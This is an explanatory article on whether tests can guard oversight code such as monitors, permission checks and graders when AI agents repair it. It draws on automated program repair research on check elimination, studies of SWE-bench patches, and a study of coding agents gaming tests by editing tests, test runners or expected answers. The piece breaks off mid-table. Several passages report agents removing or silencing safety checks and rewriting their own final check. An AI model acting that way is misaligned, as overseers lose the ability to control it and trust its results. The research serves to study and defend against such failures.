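# Do tests still protect the safety checks when an AI repairs its own oversight code?

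## What is oversight code, and what does a passing test show about a repair?

Oversight code is software that watches, limits, logs or grades what an AI system does. The need for it grew with AI agents, in which a language model receives a goal and then runs commands, edits files and operates other programs over many steps, often with nobody watching. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, so they use ordinary software to block some actions, hold others until a person approves them, and record the rest. Like any software, oversight code has bugs, and more and more often an AI agent fixes them.

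Programmers normally protect a program against bad fixes with tests, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. This protection may not work when the code being repaired is a safety check and the system repairing it is the kind the check is meant to restrain.

### Kinds of oversight code

An action monitor checks what an AI agent is about to do or has just done, and blocks or flags anything that looks dangerous. For example, if an agent tidying up a server proposed a command that would erase the customer database, the monitor would block the command before it ran. Developers now commonly use a second language model as the monitor, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The second model reads the agent's actions,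 the reasoning the agent writes out as it works, or both. A monitor has to catch plain mistakes as well as deliberate misbehaviour (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026).

A permission check is simpler because it is a fixed rule about what the agent may touch, such as a function that blocks the deletion of any file outside the agent's working folder. An approval step pauses the agent until a person agrees, say before a refund of more than $500 goes out. A log records every command the agent ran. It doesn't block any of them, but people need it to work out afterwards what happened. A grader determines whether the agent's work counts as a success. In programming, the grader is usually a set of tests together with the test runner, the program that runs them and reports which ones failed.

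A sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never touch the backups", does not belong on this list. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, point out that written safety rules are not enforced unless code blocks the forbidden action when the agent attempts it.

### Where an AI system edits the code that checks it

Self-repair means that an AI system changes code it runs on, or code that governs it, to fix a fault or improve a score. It happens in three settings, which differ a good deal in who would notice a bad edit.

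A harness is the code, prompts and rules that turn a model into an agent, and some agents can edit their own. Shah and Kathrotia divide the harness into four parts, which manage the agent's memory of the task so far, control how long it works and when it changes course, translate its decisions into commands, and verify the work before the agent may stop. An agent with write access to all four can therefore rewrite its own final check, and researchers have already built self-improving agents with this kind of access. Whether an edit stays usually depends on an automatic score.

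A coding agent typically works in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. If someone asks the agent to fix an export button, the same repository holds the tests that will check the fix, and often the settings that determine which tests run. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark for coding models, works in roughly this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it as giving a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and asking for a change that fixes the issue and passes the project's own tests. Outside a benchmark, a human maintainer may read the change before accepting it, or may only check that the tests passed.

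The remaining setting is an AI developer whose models maintain its own monitoring software. Here the agent is changing the program that will monitor its copies and successors, which need not be the program it is running in. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its codebase before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that such a review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The reviewer is useful, but it is also oversight code with faults of its own, and if Claude repairs it, Claude is changing a check on its own work.

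### How much code AI now writes

How often the developer's case arises depends partly on how much of the developer's code its models write. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed a Form S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to register its first sale of shares to the public. In *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), an article for the news site Infobae, Montoro reported that, according to the filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Over the three months to the end of September, the average engineer's daily code output was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

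Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before its coding agent, Claude Code, appeared in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The same article says the typical engineer's daily output in the second quarter of 2026 was only eight times the 2024 level, and warns that line counts overstate the gain in productivity. The jump from eight to 45 in a single quarter may partly reflect a change in what was measured, since a few engineers who each run many agents could raise an average a lot without changing the typical figure much. Montoro notes that the filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The filing also does not make clear how much of the generated code reaches production without human edits.

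None of this shows how much of that code is oversight code. Monitors, permission checks, logs and graders together probably make up less than a tenth of Anthropic's code contributions, so the 90% figure would hold whether Claude wrote all of the oversight code or none of it. Montoro reports that the filing lists automated evaluations, safety audits and code review among the work Claude takes part in, which hints that Claude wrote a good deal of the oversight code. But Claude could take part in a safety audit without editing the software that runs it.

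A related measure has the same gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how much of their research AI performs and how well they oversee their agents. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to company figures summarised by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, so people still direct and review it, but each person has far more to review than two years ago.

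### The repair loop

Automatic repairs tend to follow the same loop in every setting. Researchers call it generate-and-validate, and *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) describes it clearly.

Automated repair starts with a failing test, where the program either returns a wrong answer or crashes. The repair system looks for the lines most likely to be at fault and proposes a patch, a change to the code. Early systems did this mechanically. GenProg, one of the first, could copy in a statement from elsewhere in the program, swap one statement for another, or delete one. A modern agent reads the code and writes the patch itself, so it can make a far wider range of edits, still including deletion. The test runner then runs the tests on the patched program, and a rule called the acceptance gate determines whether the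 patch is kept. If it is rejected, the system tries again. In the simplest version, every test must pass.

Shah and Kathrotia write the goal for agents that edit their own harness as a formula. The loop searches for the harness with the highest expected rate of solved tasks, subject to two conditions. The average number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) used per task must stay within a set limit. The acceptance gate must also return 1 rather than 0, which requires that the changed code runs and that results do not get worse on held-out tasks, which are kept apart from those the system uses to find its improvements.

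This gate is stricter than "all tests pass", but no term in the formula measures oversight. If none of the tasks depends on whether a permission check works, a harness gets the same score with or without the check. The budget may even slightly favor removing a monitor that is itself a language model, because such a monitor uses tokens every time it runs.

### Plausible patches and correct ones

A patch is plausible if it passes every available test, and correct if it does what the software is required to do, including on untested inputs. A plausible patch can be incorrect because a test suite checks only a few inputs from a range that is usually far too large to cover. Correctness is also hard to measure. Ginelli and colleagues count a patch as correct if it is identical to a human developer's fix or equivalent to it in meaning. This definition is workable, but it treats the human fix as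 the standard.

An invented example shows how wide the gap can be, even for a one-line check. Suppose a permission check should keep an agent from deleting files outside its working folder. In a file path, a folder name of just two dots means "go up one folder", so the programmer made the check block every path with two dots in a row. The check blocks `../payroll.db`, which is one level above the working folder, but it also blocks `build/notes..old`, a harmless file inside the folder. Blocking something harmless is a false alarm, and letting through something harmful is a miss. After a user complains about the false alarm, a programmer writes a test that requires the check to allow `build/notes..old`, and the check fails it. The suite's only other test requires the check to block `../payroll.db`.

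| Version of the check | `build/notes..old` (tested, harmless) | `../payroll.db` (tested, harmful) | `build/draft..old` (untested, harmless) | `build/../../payroll.db` (untested, harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: block any path with two dots in a row | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Delete the check | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Exempt the one file in the complaint | allowed | blocked | blocked | blocked |
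| Block only paths that begin with two dots | allowed | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Work out where the path really leads, and block it if that is outside the folder | allowed | blocked | allowed | blocked |

Three of the four repairs pass both tests, but only the one in the last row is correct. The other two overfit, meaning that they pass the visible tests without having the general behaviour those tests are meant to check. Exempting the one file special-cases the test input, which is the plainest form of overfitting, and leaves every similar false alarm in place. The repair that checks only the start of the path is more worrying because it looks sensible and clears up the false alarms, but lets an agent delete the payroll file using a path that enters the `build` folder and then leads back out.

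Deleting the check fails here only because of the older test. Removing a faulty safety check instead of correcting it is called check elimination, and research on program repair found that patches that pass all the tests quite often do this.

### Why a safety check is an odd thing to test

Most code is useful because of what it does with common inputs. If a repair breaks the sort button, the tests probably press that button, and if they don't, users soon will. A safety check, however, is useful because of what it does with inputs that rarely occur.

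IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of actions, or one in 47,000. Suppose an engineer tests a repaired monitor by replaying 10,000 ordinary actions, picked at random. If blocks fall independently at that rate, there is roughly an 81% chance that the sample contains no action the old monitor would have blocked, in which case a monitor with its blocking code removed would produce the same results as a working one. For a 95% chance of including at least one blocked action, the engineer would need about 141,000 actions. Real blocks probably come in clusters, which makes missing them all more likely, and some will be false alarms, so harmful actions are rarer still.

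Engineers can test a monitor on dangerous inputs they write by hand, such as `../payroll.db`, instead of random traffic. But then the suite protects against the dangers they thought of, and in the example they had not thought of the detour.

Some self-improving harnesses automatically prune code that did not run during their trials. This is useful for most code, but a safeguard against a rare event looks like dead code until the event occurs. Shah and Kathrotia recommend tests that deliberately inject faults, partly to keep such pruning from removing rarely used defences.

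False alarms are also more likely to be reported than misses. A false alarm interrupts someone who was trying to get something done. That person knows at once that the check was wrong, has the exact input, and has every reason to report it. A miss produces no error message. The action goes through, and the user who asked for it may be happy with the result. Someone has to look for misses, and few people are available to do it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent work a week for a closer look, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

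Bug reports about a safety check are therefore likely to be lopsided, and many of the failing tests come from these reports. Most of those tests will require the check to let something through, and far fewer will require it to block something. If a repair loop works only from complaints, little prevents it from removing the blocking part entirely.

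## Why do repairs that pass the tests so often delete the check?

Automatic repair systems were removing safety checks to pass uneven test suites well before language models wrote much code. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published patches of three such systems in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Most of the patches that actually passed their tests worked by deleting code, and in at least two cases the deleted code had protected the program from a security hole.

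### GenProg's 55 repairs

GenProg was the best known of the three systems. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reports that it repaired 55 of 105 bugs from eight open-source C programs, at an average cost of $7.32 per successful run. The programs had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests in total.

GenProg starts with random patches, keeps and recombines the ones that pass more tests, and stops when a patch passes every test. For each edit, it picks a statement and, with equal probability, deletes it, replaces it with a copied statement, or inserts a copied statement before it.

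The repair tool chooses which statements to edit by weighting them according to the tests that run them. A statement gets a weight of 1.0 if only failing tests run it, 0.1 if both failing and passing tests run it, and 0 if no test runs it. This is a sensible way to look for a fault, but it also steers the edits towards code that no passing test runs, where a deletion is least likely to break anything the tests can detect.

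The other two systems were built on GenProg. RSRepair kept GenProg's edits and test scripts but searched at random, and its developers reported success on all 24 bugs they tried. AE tried every possible single edit in order, and its developers reported fixing 54 of the 105 bugs.

### 414 patches, of which 5 were correct

Qi and colleagues applied each published patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the test inputs and compared the outputs with the right ones. This ought to have been a formality, because all three systems are meant to keep only plausible patches. In fact just 110 of GenProg's 414 patches were plausible. (The number of patches is larger than the number of bugs because GenProg ran ten times on each bug.)

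The researchers then read every plausible patch in context to see whether it repaired the bug. Only 5 of GenProg's patches did, and those 5 covered 2 bugs. For each wrong patch, the researchers also had a test that the patch failed and the human developer's version passed, which left little room for the differences of opinion that can arise when judging correctness by reading.

| System | Bugs reported fixed | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible and equivalent to one deletion |
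|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 414 | 110 | 5 (for 2 bugs) | 104 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 120 | 44 | 4 (for 2 bugs) | 37 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 (for 3 bugs) | 22 |

The last column counts patches that have the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or as adding one instruction that returns from a function or exits the program before the code that follows can run. Many GenProg patches made several edits in different places but had the same effect as a single deletion.

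The figure of 104 out of 110 overstates the pattern a little because many of the patches are repeat attempts at the same bugs. Counted by bug, GenProg's share was still 14 out of 18, or about 78%, according to Qi and colleagues' conference slides (2015).

### Two faults in the test runners

GenProg accepted its other 304 patches even though each gave a wrong output on at least one test input. It accepted most of them because of mistakes in the software that ran the tests.

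One mistake was in the tests for libtiff, a library for reading and writing TIFF image files. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, with 0 meaning success. Such a script would pass an image converter that returned 0 even if the picture it produced was garbage. This let through 137 of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's developers had written the scripts to check human work. The scripts may have served well enough for that, since a human programmer is unlikely to submit a converter that produces the wrong picture and reports success.

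In the PHP case, the program under repair was the interpreter that runs the PHP programming language. The script that ran the tests and reported the results was also written in PHP, and GenProg's test runner mistakenly ran it on the patched interpreter. A patch could therefore change the reported result directly, whatever happened in the test itself. The test runner also discarded the part of the exit status that records a crash, so if a patch broke the interpreter badly enough to crash the script, the crash counted as a pass. One accepted patch amounted to making the interpreter quit at once with exit code 0.

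Only 29 of GenProg's PHP patches were plausible. (The paper is inconsistent about the total, which was either 196 or 167.)

GenProg kept whichever changes scored well. Because the grader ran on the code under repair, changes that broke the grader scored well, so GenProg kept them without understanding the test script or intending to cheat. An agent that can edit its own final check is in a similar position, but it can also read the check and work out how to get past it.

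### Kali, a tool that only deletes

Because so many of the plausible patches were deletions, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair system that only removes functionality. It can delete a statement or a block, force an `if` to go the same way every time, or insert an early return so that the rest of a function doesn't run. It ranks the program's statements, putting first the ones that failing tests run and passing tests mostly don't, and works through the top 500. This gave it fewer than 1,700 patches to try for each bug, while the earlier systems seem to have had tens of thousands.

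With the test scripts repaired, Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 3. GenProg had found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2, and AE for 27 and 3. So on these bugs, the ability to insert and replace code gave the earlier systems no advantage over deletion alone.

Kali is still not a good repair tool. Its patches were wrong for 24 of the 27 bugs, and its developers advised against using it to produce fixes. They thought it might help programmers locate bugs, because its deletions often fell on or near the line that the human fix changed.

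### Check elimination

Qi and colleagues describe two cases of check elimination that led to security holes.

The first was in libtiff. Before loading part of an image, a program typically multiplies the number of items by the size of each to work out how much memory it needs. If the product is too big for the space that holds it, it wraps round to a much smaller number. This integer overflow can lead the program to reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. libtiff had a check for this, but it was coded wrongly and fired when it shouldn't have, and the generated patches removed it.

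That reopened a security hole from an earlier version of libtiff. According to *CVE-2006-2025 Detail*, the hole's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could use a specially made TIFF image to crash the program and possibly run their own code.

The other case was in fbc, a compiler for a dialect of BASIC. It had a check against buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The check was too cautious and rejected some input that would have fitted. The patches again removed the check, which made the overflow possible. Kali generated a plausible patch for this bug in 2.4 minutes. The patch changed the same `if` condition that the human developer changed, but disabled it instead of correcting it.

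In both cases, the test suite had one test that failed because the check fired when it shouldn't have, but no test that required the check to fire when it should. Removing the check therefore fixed the failing test and could not break any other.

Repairs deleted ordinary features in the same way. Qi (2015), a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, also examined GenProg's earliest published patches. One patch, for a small web server, removed the comparison that recognised POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. The server then answered every such request with an error. The first visitor to submit a form would have exposed that fault, but nobody would notice that libtiff's overflow check was missing until libtiff processed a malicious image.

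Qi and colleagues also saw a possible benefit in some check removals. The web server lighttpd would not start if its configuration file contained an unrecognized setting. The patches removed that check, so the server started anyway, which may well be better for a web server than not running at all. This argument doesn't apply to a permission check or an action monitor, because their purpose is to stop things.

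### Why the search finds a deletion first

A weak test suite lets a deletion pass, but it usually lets the correct repair pass too. The repair systems still ended up with deletions, largely because far more wrong patches than correct ones pass the tests. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) examined 1,104 search spaces, the sets of patches a system could try for a given bug. A search space typically held at most one correct patch and orders of magnitude more wrong patches that passed every test. A system that stops at the first passing patch will therefore usually stop at a wrong one.

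Giving a system more kinds of edit doesn't reliably help. The same analysis found that larger search spaces contain correct patches for more bugs, but can still lead a system to find fewer correct patches. The system has more candidates to test, and more wrong patches pass the tests before it reaches a correct one.

The test score also gives a search little guidance. For most of the 105 bugs only one test failed, and a patch that is halfway to the right answer still fails that test, so it scores no better than no patch at all. Qi and colleagues suggest that GenProg's search could therefore easily amount to random guessing, and they note that RSRepair, which guesses at random by design, reportedly found patches faster. Random guessing favours repairs that take a single edit and no new code, such as deletions.

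Human programmers work with the same weak tests but mostly don't delete checks, because they know what the program is for. A language model can also read the code and its comments, so it might delete checks less often than GenProg did.

### Stronger tests, and then no patches

Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts and added tests that exposed every wrong patch they had found. They then reran GenProg, with the same random seeds, on each bug where it had produced a wrong patch.

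GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs. All 13 passed the stronger tests but were wrong. The researchers wrote two more tests to rule these patches out and reran GenProg, which then produced no patches.

The most likely reason is that GenProg had few correct patches to find. The search space of SPR, a later system that can write new conditions, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those were also in GenProg's search space. Better tests can reject wrong repairs, but they don't help a system find a correct repair that it is unable to write.

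For a safety check, "no patch" is a fairly good result. The over-cautious check stays in place, and the person who complained about it waits for a human to fix it. The amount of work needed to get that result is more worrying. The researchers wrote their new tests after studying particular wrong patches, and the first round still let 13 more through. Most projects will not have a team to analyse each bad patch and write a test against it.

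### When removing code is the right repair

It would be a mistake to reject every patch that removes a check. All 5 of GenProg's correct patches were deletions. Qi's thesis prints the code for both bugs involved, and in one of them the deleted lines were an obsolete check in a PHP function for comparing strings. The human developer had deleted the same lines. In the other, the deleted lines let Python accept two-digit years, a feature that its developers had deliberately dropped. (By Qi and colleagues' count, 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes of this sort, with nothing actually broken.)

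Tests can't distinguish deleting the obsolete PHP check from deleting libtiff's overflow check, because each deletion makes a failing test pass and breaks no other test. Telling the two repairs apart requires knowing what each check was there to prevent.

Ginelli and colleagues tested deletion on a much larger and less selective sample. They ran jKali, a Java version of Kali, on 1,918 failed builds of open-source Java projects. A build is an automatic compile-and-test run after a change, and in each of these builds a single test had failed or crashed. jKali found a plausible deletion for 52 builds, or just under 3%, compared with about 26% of the bugs in Kali's original trial. They think the earlier figures were too high because the benchmarks were small and hand-picked. So the high share of deletions in the 2015 results applies to the patches that passed the tests, and for most bugs no simple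 deletion will pass.

The deletion was correct in only 2 of the 52 builds. In 24 others, the test suite was too weak to detect what had been deleted. In 11, the failing test was flaky, meaning it passes or fails unpredictably, and it happened to pass after an irrelevant edit, and in 9 the test itself was wrong.

In the remaining 6 builds, which are the most relevant to monitors, the deletion stopped the test from reaching the comparison that had been failing. For example, one test examined a record's "priority" value only if the record had one, and the patch deleted the line that stored the priority. A test that checks that each of a monitor's alerts is properly labelled has the same weakness. If a patch stops the monitor from raising alerts, the test has nothing to check and passes.

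Ginelli and colleagues also looked at what the human developers did about the 52 builds. In 6 cases the developers removed code too, half the time by undoing a recent change. In 19 they left the program alone and corrected the test. A wrong deletion can therefore still be useful to a person as a hint that the test is mistaken or that some code has no real test. It is less reliable as a guide to where the bug is, because in 8 of the 14 cases where the developers changed the program, they changed a completely different place. Qi and colleagues had a more encouraging result with Kali.

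### An invented example: the monitor that never blocks

This example is invented, but it has the same gap as the libtiff and fbc cases. A monitor reads each command an AI agent wants to run, and its only purpose is to stop the agent from overwriting the company's main database, `prod.db`. The agent copies files with `cp source destination`, which replaces the destination if it already exists.

```
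def allowed(command):
    words = command.split()
    if words[0] == "cp" and "prod.db" in words:
        return False
    return True
```

The rule is too broad because it blocks any copy command that mentions the database. It correctly blocks `cp empty.db prod.db`, which would replace the database with an empty file, but it also blocks `cp prod.db monday.db`, which makes Monday's backup. The team complains, and an agent gets the job of fixing the monitor. The test suite requires the monitor to allow 20 harmless commands, including the backup, but contains no harmful commands.

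A narrow fix changes the condition to `words[2] == "prod.db"`, so the monitor blocks a copy only if the database is the destination. The other patch deletes the rule, so the monitor never blocks anything.

| Version | Tests passed | `cp prod.db monday.db` (tested, harmless) | `cp empty.db prod.db` (untested, harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 of 20 | blocked | blocked |
| Narrow fix | 20 of 20 | allowed | blocked |
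| Never blocks | 20 of 20 | allowed | allowed |

Both patches pass every test. Adding more tests of the same kind would not separate them, because a monitor that never blocks anything will pass any suite in which every test requires it to allow something. Adding one test that requires the monitor to block a harmful command would be enough to reject the patch that never blocks, though not every bad patch.

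GenProg repairs C, but a search using its rules here would easily find the deletion. Only the failing backup test reaches the line `return False`, so that line has a weight of 1.0, while the other three statements have 0.1 each. GenProg would pick that line about three times in four and delete it in a third of those cases, so about a quarter of its first edits would switch the monitor off and pass all 20 tests. It could never produce the narrow fix, because it would have to copy the new condition from elsewhere in the program, and the condition isn't there. If the team added a test requiring the monitor to block `cp empty.db prod.db`, GenProg would find no repair, as happened with the real bugs.

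Test coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is a common measure of how thorough a test suite is. In this example, the 20 tests run every line of the monitor before the repair. After the narrow fix, none of them runs `return False`, so coverage falls. After the deletion, the tests still run every remaining line. An acceptance gate that required full coverage would therefore reject the narrow fix and keep the monitor that never blocks.

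Including harmful commands in the test suite also does little good if the tests don't check the right result. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a charting program that crashed when asked to draw a chart with no data. The repair tool jKali patched it by making the drawing function return immediately, so it never drew anything. Two tests called the function, one with no data and one with a missing value, but both checked only that it didn't crash. A test that sends the monitor a harmful command and checks only that the monitor keeps running would have the same flaw.

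Xiong and colleagues built a tool to catch bad patches without requiring anyone to specify the correct outputs. It generates new inputs and estimates whether the unpatched program handles each one correctly by comparing the sequence of statements that runs with the sequences from existing passing and failing tests. A good patch should change the program's behavior on the failing inputs and leave it mostly unchanged on the passing ones. In a trial on 139 patches, the tool rejected 56.3% of the incorrect ones and none of the correct ones.

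The tool would probably misjudge repairs to the monitor, though. When the original monitor checks `cp empty.db prod.db`, it runs exactly the same statements as when it wrongly blocks the backup. The tool would therefore tend to class this harmful command as another false alarm, and would count it in the deletion's favour for letting the command through and against the narrow fix for still blocking it. Because the monitor's code runs identically for a false alarm and a justified block, a person or some other source outside the program has to specify which commands are harmful.

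## Do today's AI agents still do this, even to code that checks them?

GenProg and the tools built on it edited programs almost blindly, so their results may be a poor guide to what a modern agent will do. A language model can read a safety check and the complaint that led to the repair, so it may correct the check instead of deleting it. On this view, the earlier tools deleted checks because they were crude, and this should happen less often as models improve.

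The objection is partly right, because agents built on language models seem to delete much less code than GenProg did, and the best models of late 2026 rarely cheat in independent tests. But many patches that pass their tests are still wrong, and at least one of them switched off a safety check much as GenProg's patches did. A search that rewards high scores can also lead an agent to disable the code that checks it, even if the model understands that code well.

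### Comparing passing patches with the human fix

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The patches came from three agent tools, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, which were among the best at the time. Each had solved between 53% and 62% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had screened for quality.

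Some of the wrong patches were easy to find. SWE-bench ran only the test files that the human developers had changed when they fixed the bug, so a patch could break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. One of them changed how Django, a framework for building websites, encoded users' session data, apparently in a way that the existing decoder couldn't read.

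The researchers built PatchDiff to find faults that no existing test covered. It looks for differences in behaviour between a generated patch and the human fix. It first finds functions that use the changed code and that the project's own tests call directly. It then gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. Finally, PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on each version and keeps it only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once, which removes many flaky tests.

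PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). About 83% of these patches had also passed the project's full set of tests.

A difference is not always a mistake, because the human fix may include an unrelated change or the test may use an input that the program was never meant to handle. Wang and colleagues therefore examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because they left two-thirds of the sample undecided.

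Even so, this is a big improvement on GenProg, whose plausible patches were wrong about 95% of the time, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ. The kind of mistake also changed, since GenProg typically removed too much and these agents more often added too much. Only 4 of the 77 patches behaved differently because the agent had left out something that the human fix did. In 21 cases the agent had changed something extra, and 13 of those patches added code for more situations, such as additional safety checks.

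### A check that an agent switched off

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something that had worked. Wang and colleagues describe one that is a clear case of check elimination.

The patch was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy can create a point from two coordinates, which must be real numbers, so a check raises an error if either one is imaginary. A user reported that the check rejected the valid point (1, 2) when the setting `evaluate` was off. With that setting off, the function that the check used to look for an imaginary part returned, for every number, a value that Python treats as "true", so the check handled every number as imaginary.

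The human developer corrected the check so that it tested whether the imaginary part was zero. CodeStory's patch instead ran the check only when `evaluate` was on, which removed the false alarm but let imaginary coordinates through whenever the setting was off. PatchDiff exposed the fault with a test that tried to create a point from the imaginary number *i* and 1. CodeStory's version created the point, which the human version rejected.

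The tests had the same gap as in the libtiff case, because none required the check to fire for a truly imaginary coordinate with `evaluate` off. The agent could read the code but still chose a repair that silenced the check.

CodeStory's patch did less damage than deleting the check entirely, because the check still worked under the default setting. But a similar fault in a monitor could be harder to notice than a full deletion. Suppose an agent fixed a permission check by switching it off for overnight jobs. An engineer who tried a forbidden command during the day would see the check block it and conclude that the repair was fine.

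This case shows that a language model can make this mistake on a small, readable piece of code. However, one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and the tools in this study are now old.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches instead of running extra tests on them. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest dated from autumn 2025.

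Maintainers can be strict, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug, but rejected others for untidy code or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the result doesn't mean that half of the patches were wrong. The reasons patches failed also shifted as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, for example, many patches went from failing the tests to having only code-quality problems. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor could have revised the patch after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what the models can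 do.

The more useful lesson for oversight code is that a careful reader catches faults that the tests miss. But the maintainers had unusually good conditions for careful reading. The human fixes in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, and METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their work highly. A maintainer with a long queue of large changes would probably notice less.

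Tests can also be too strict. As OpenAI points out in a discussion of coding benchmarks, developers often write tests to check one particular change, so a test may reject a correct patch that solves the problem in another way. This seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 bugs and found a valid patch for only one of those bugs.

### What happens to AI-written security fixes

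There is less evidence on security fixes, where a patch that removes the behaviour it was supposed to protect would matter most. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined why maintainers reject security changes that AI agents propose. Most rejected changes got no feedback or lapsed because nobody acted on them. When maintainers gave a reason, it was usually a bug, a design flaw or missing tests. Records like these can't show how often an AI-written fix quietly removes a protection, because most contain no explanation and a fix that fooled the maintainer would not have been rejected.

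Accepted changes are therefore the better place to look. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes in which agents reorganised existing Python code. Maintainers accepted 73.5% of them, including some that triggered new warnings from Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security problems. The maintainers left no visible discussion of security on those changes, but they may have considered the warnings without writing anything down, and Bandit warnings often turn out to be harmless.

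### Seven ways to game a software test

The agents behind these patches may simply have made mistakes. But an agent can also pass tests by taking a shortcut instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, sorts reward hacking by coding agents into seven kinds. The team used an automated reviewer to look for them in records of Qwen-Turbo, one of its own models, working on training tasks. The records included the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the edits it made.

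| Behaviour | Share of runs | Share of these runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's stored history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing a patch by reasoning about how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the test runner or its settings | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for information about the fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
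| Copying a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing the tests or their expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| *All runs* | | *60.0%* |

The benchmarks SpecBench and EvilGenie use held-out tests to try to measure overfitting, in which an agent fits its code to the visible tests. The behaviours closest to check elimination are changing the tests and changing the test runner, because in both the agent edits code that checks its work.

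Runs with either kind of tampering passed less often than average. The Qwen team had closed off several known shortcuts before these runs, and takes the low pass rates as a sign that this worked. But an agent may be more likely to tamper when it is stuck on a hard task, in which case the pass rate would be low even if tampering improved its chances. The figures can't separate these explanations. Some of the edits may also have been legitimate, since the category includes changes to time limits and to the versions of software a project uses.

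The team then trained copies of Qwen-Turbo with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. It rewarded one copy for test results alone to see how that affected its behaviour. Another copy trained with a monitor that read the record of each run and lowered the reward for known shortcuts.

Across three versions of SWE-bench, the copy trained without the monitor passed the tests while using a recognised shortcut in 28.6% of runs, compared with 0.56% for the copy trained with it. The copy without the monitor passed without a recognised shortcut in 40.2% of runs, compared with 60.5% for the copy with it. Late in training without the monitor, the model could keep passing tests at a high rate while passing much less often without shortcuts.

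This is good evidence that training an agent on a score can lead it to cheat, and that penalties for known kinds of cheating can work. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the same monitor both penalised the cheating and counted it. If the model had learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't recognise, runs that used it would have counted as clean. The Qwen team tried to limit this by having an AI reviewer look for new shortcuts between rounds of training. The monitor also focused on agents that looked up the answer, so it may not work as well on agents that remove checks.

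### How much cheating varies between models

Qwen-Turbo is not among the strongest current models, and newer ones differ widely. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

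| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
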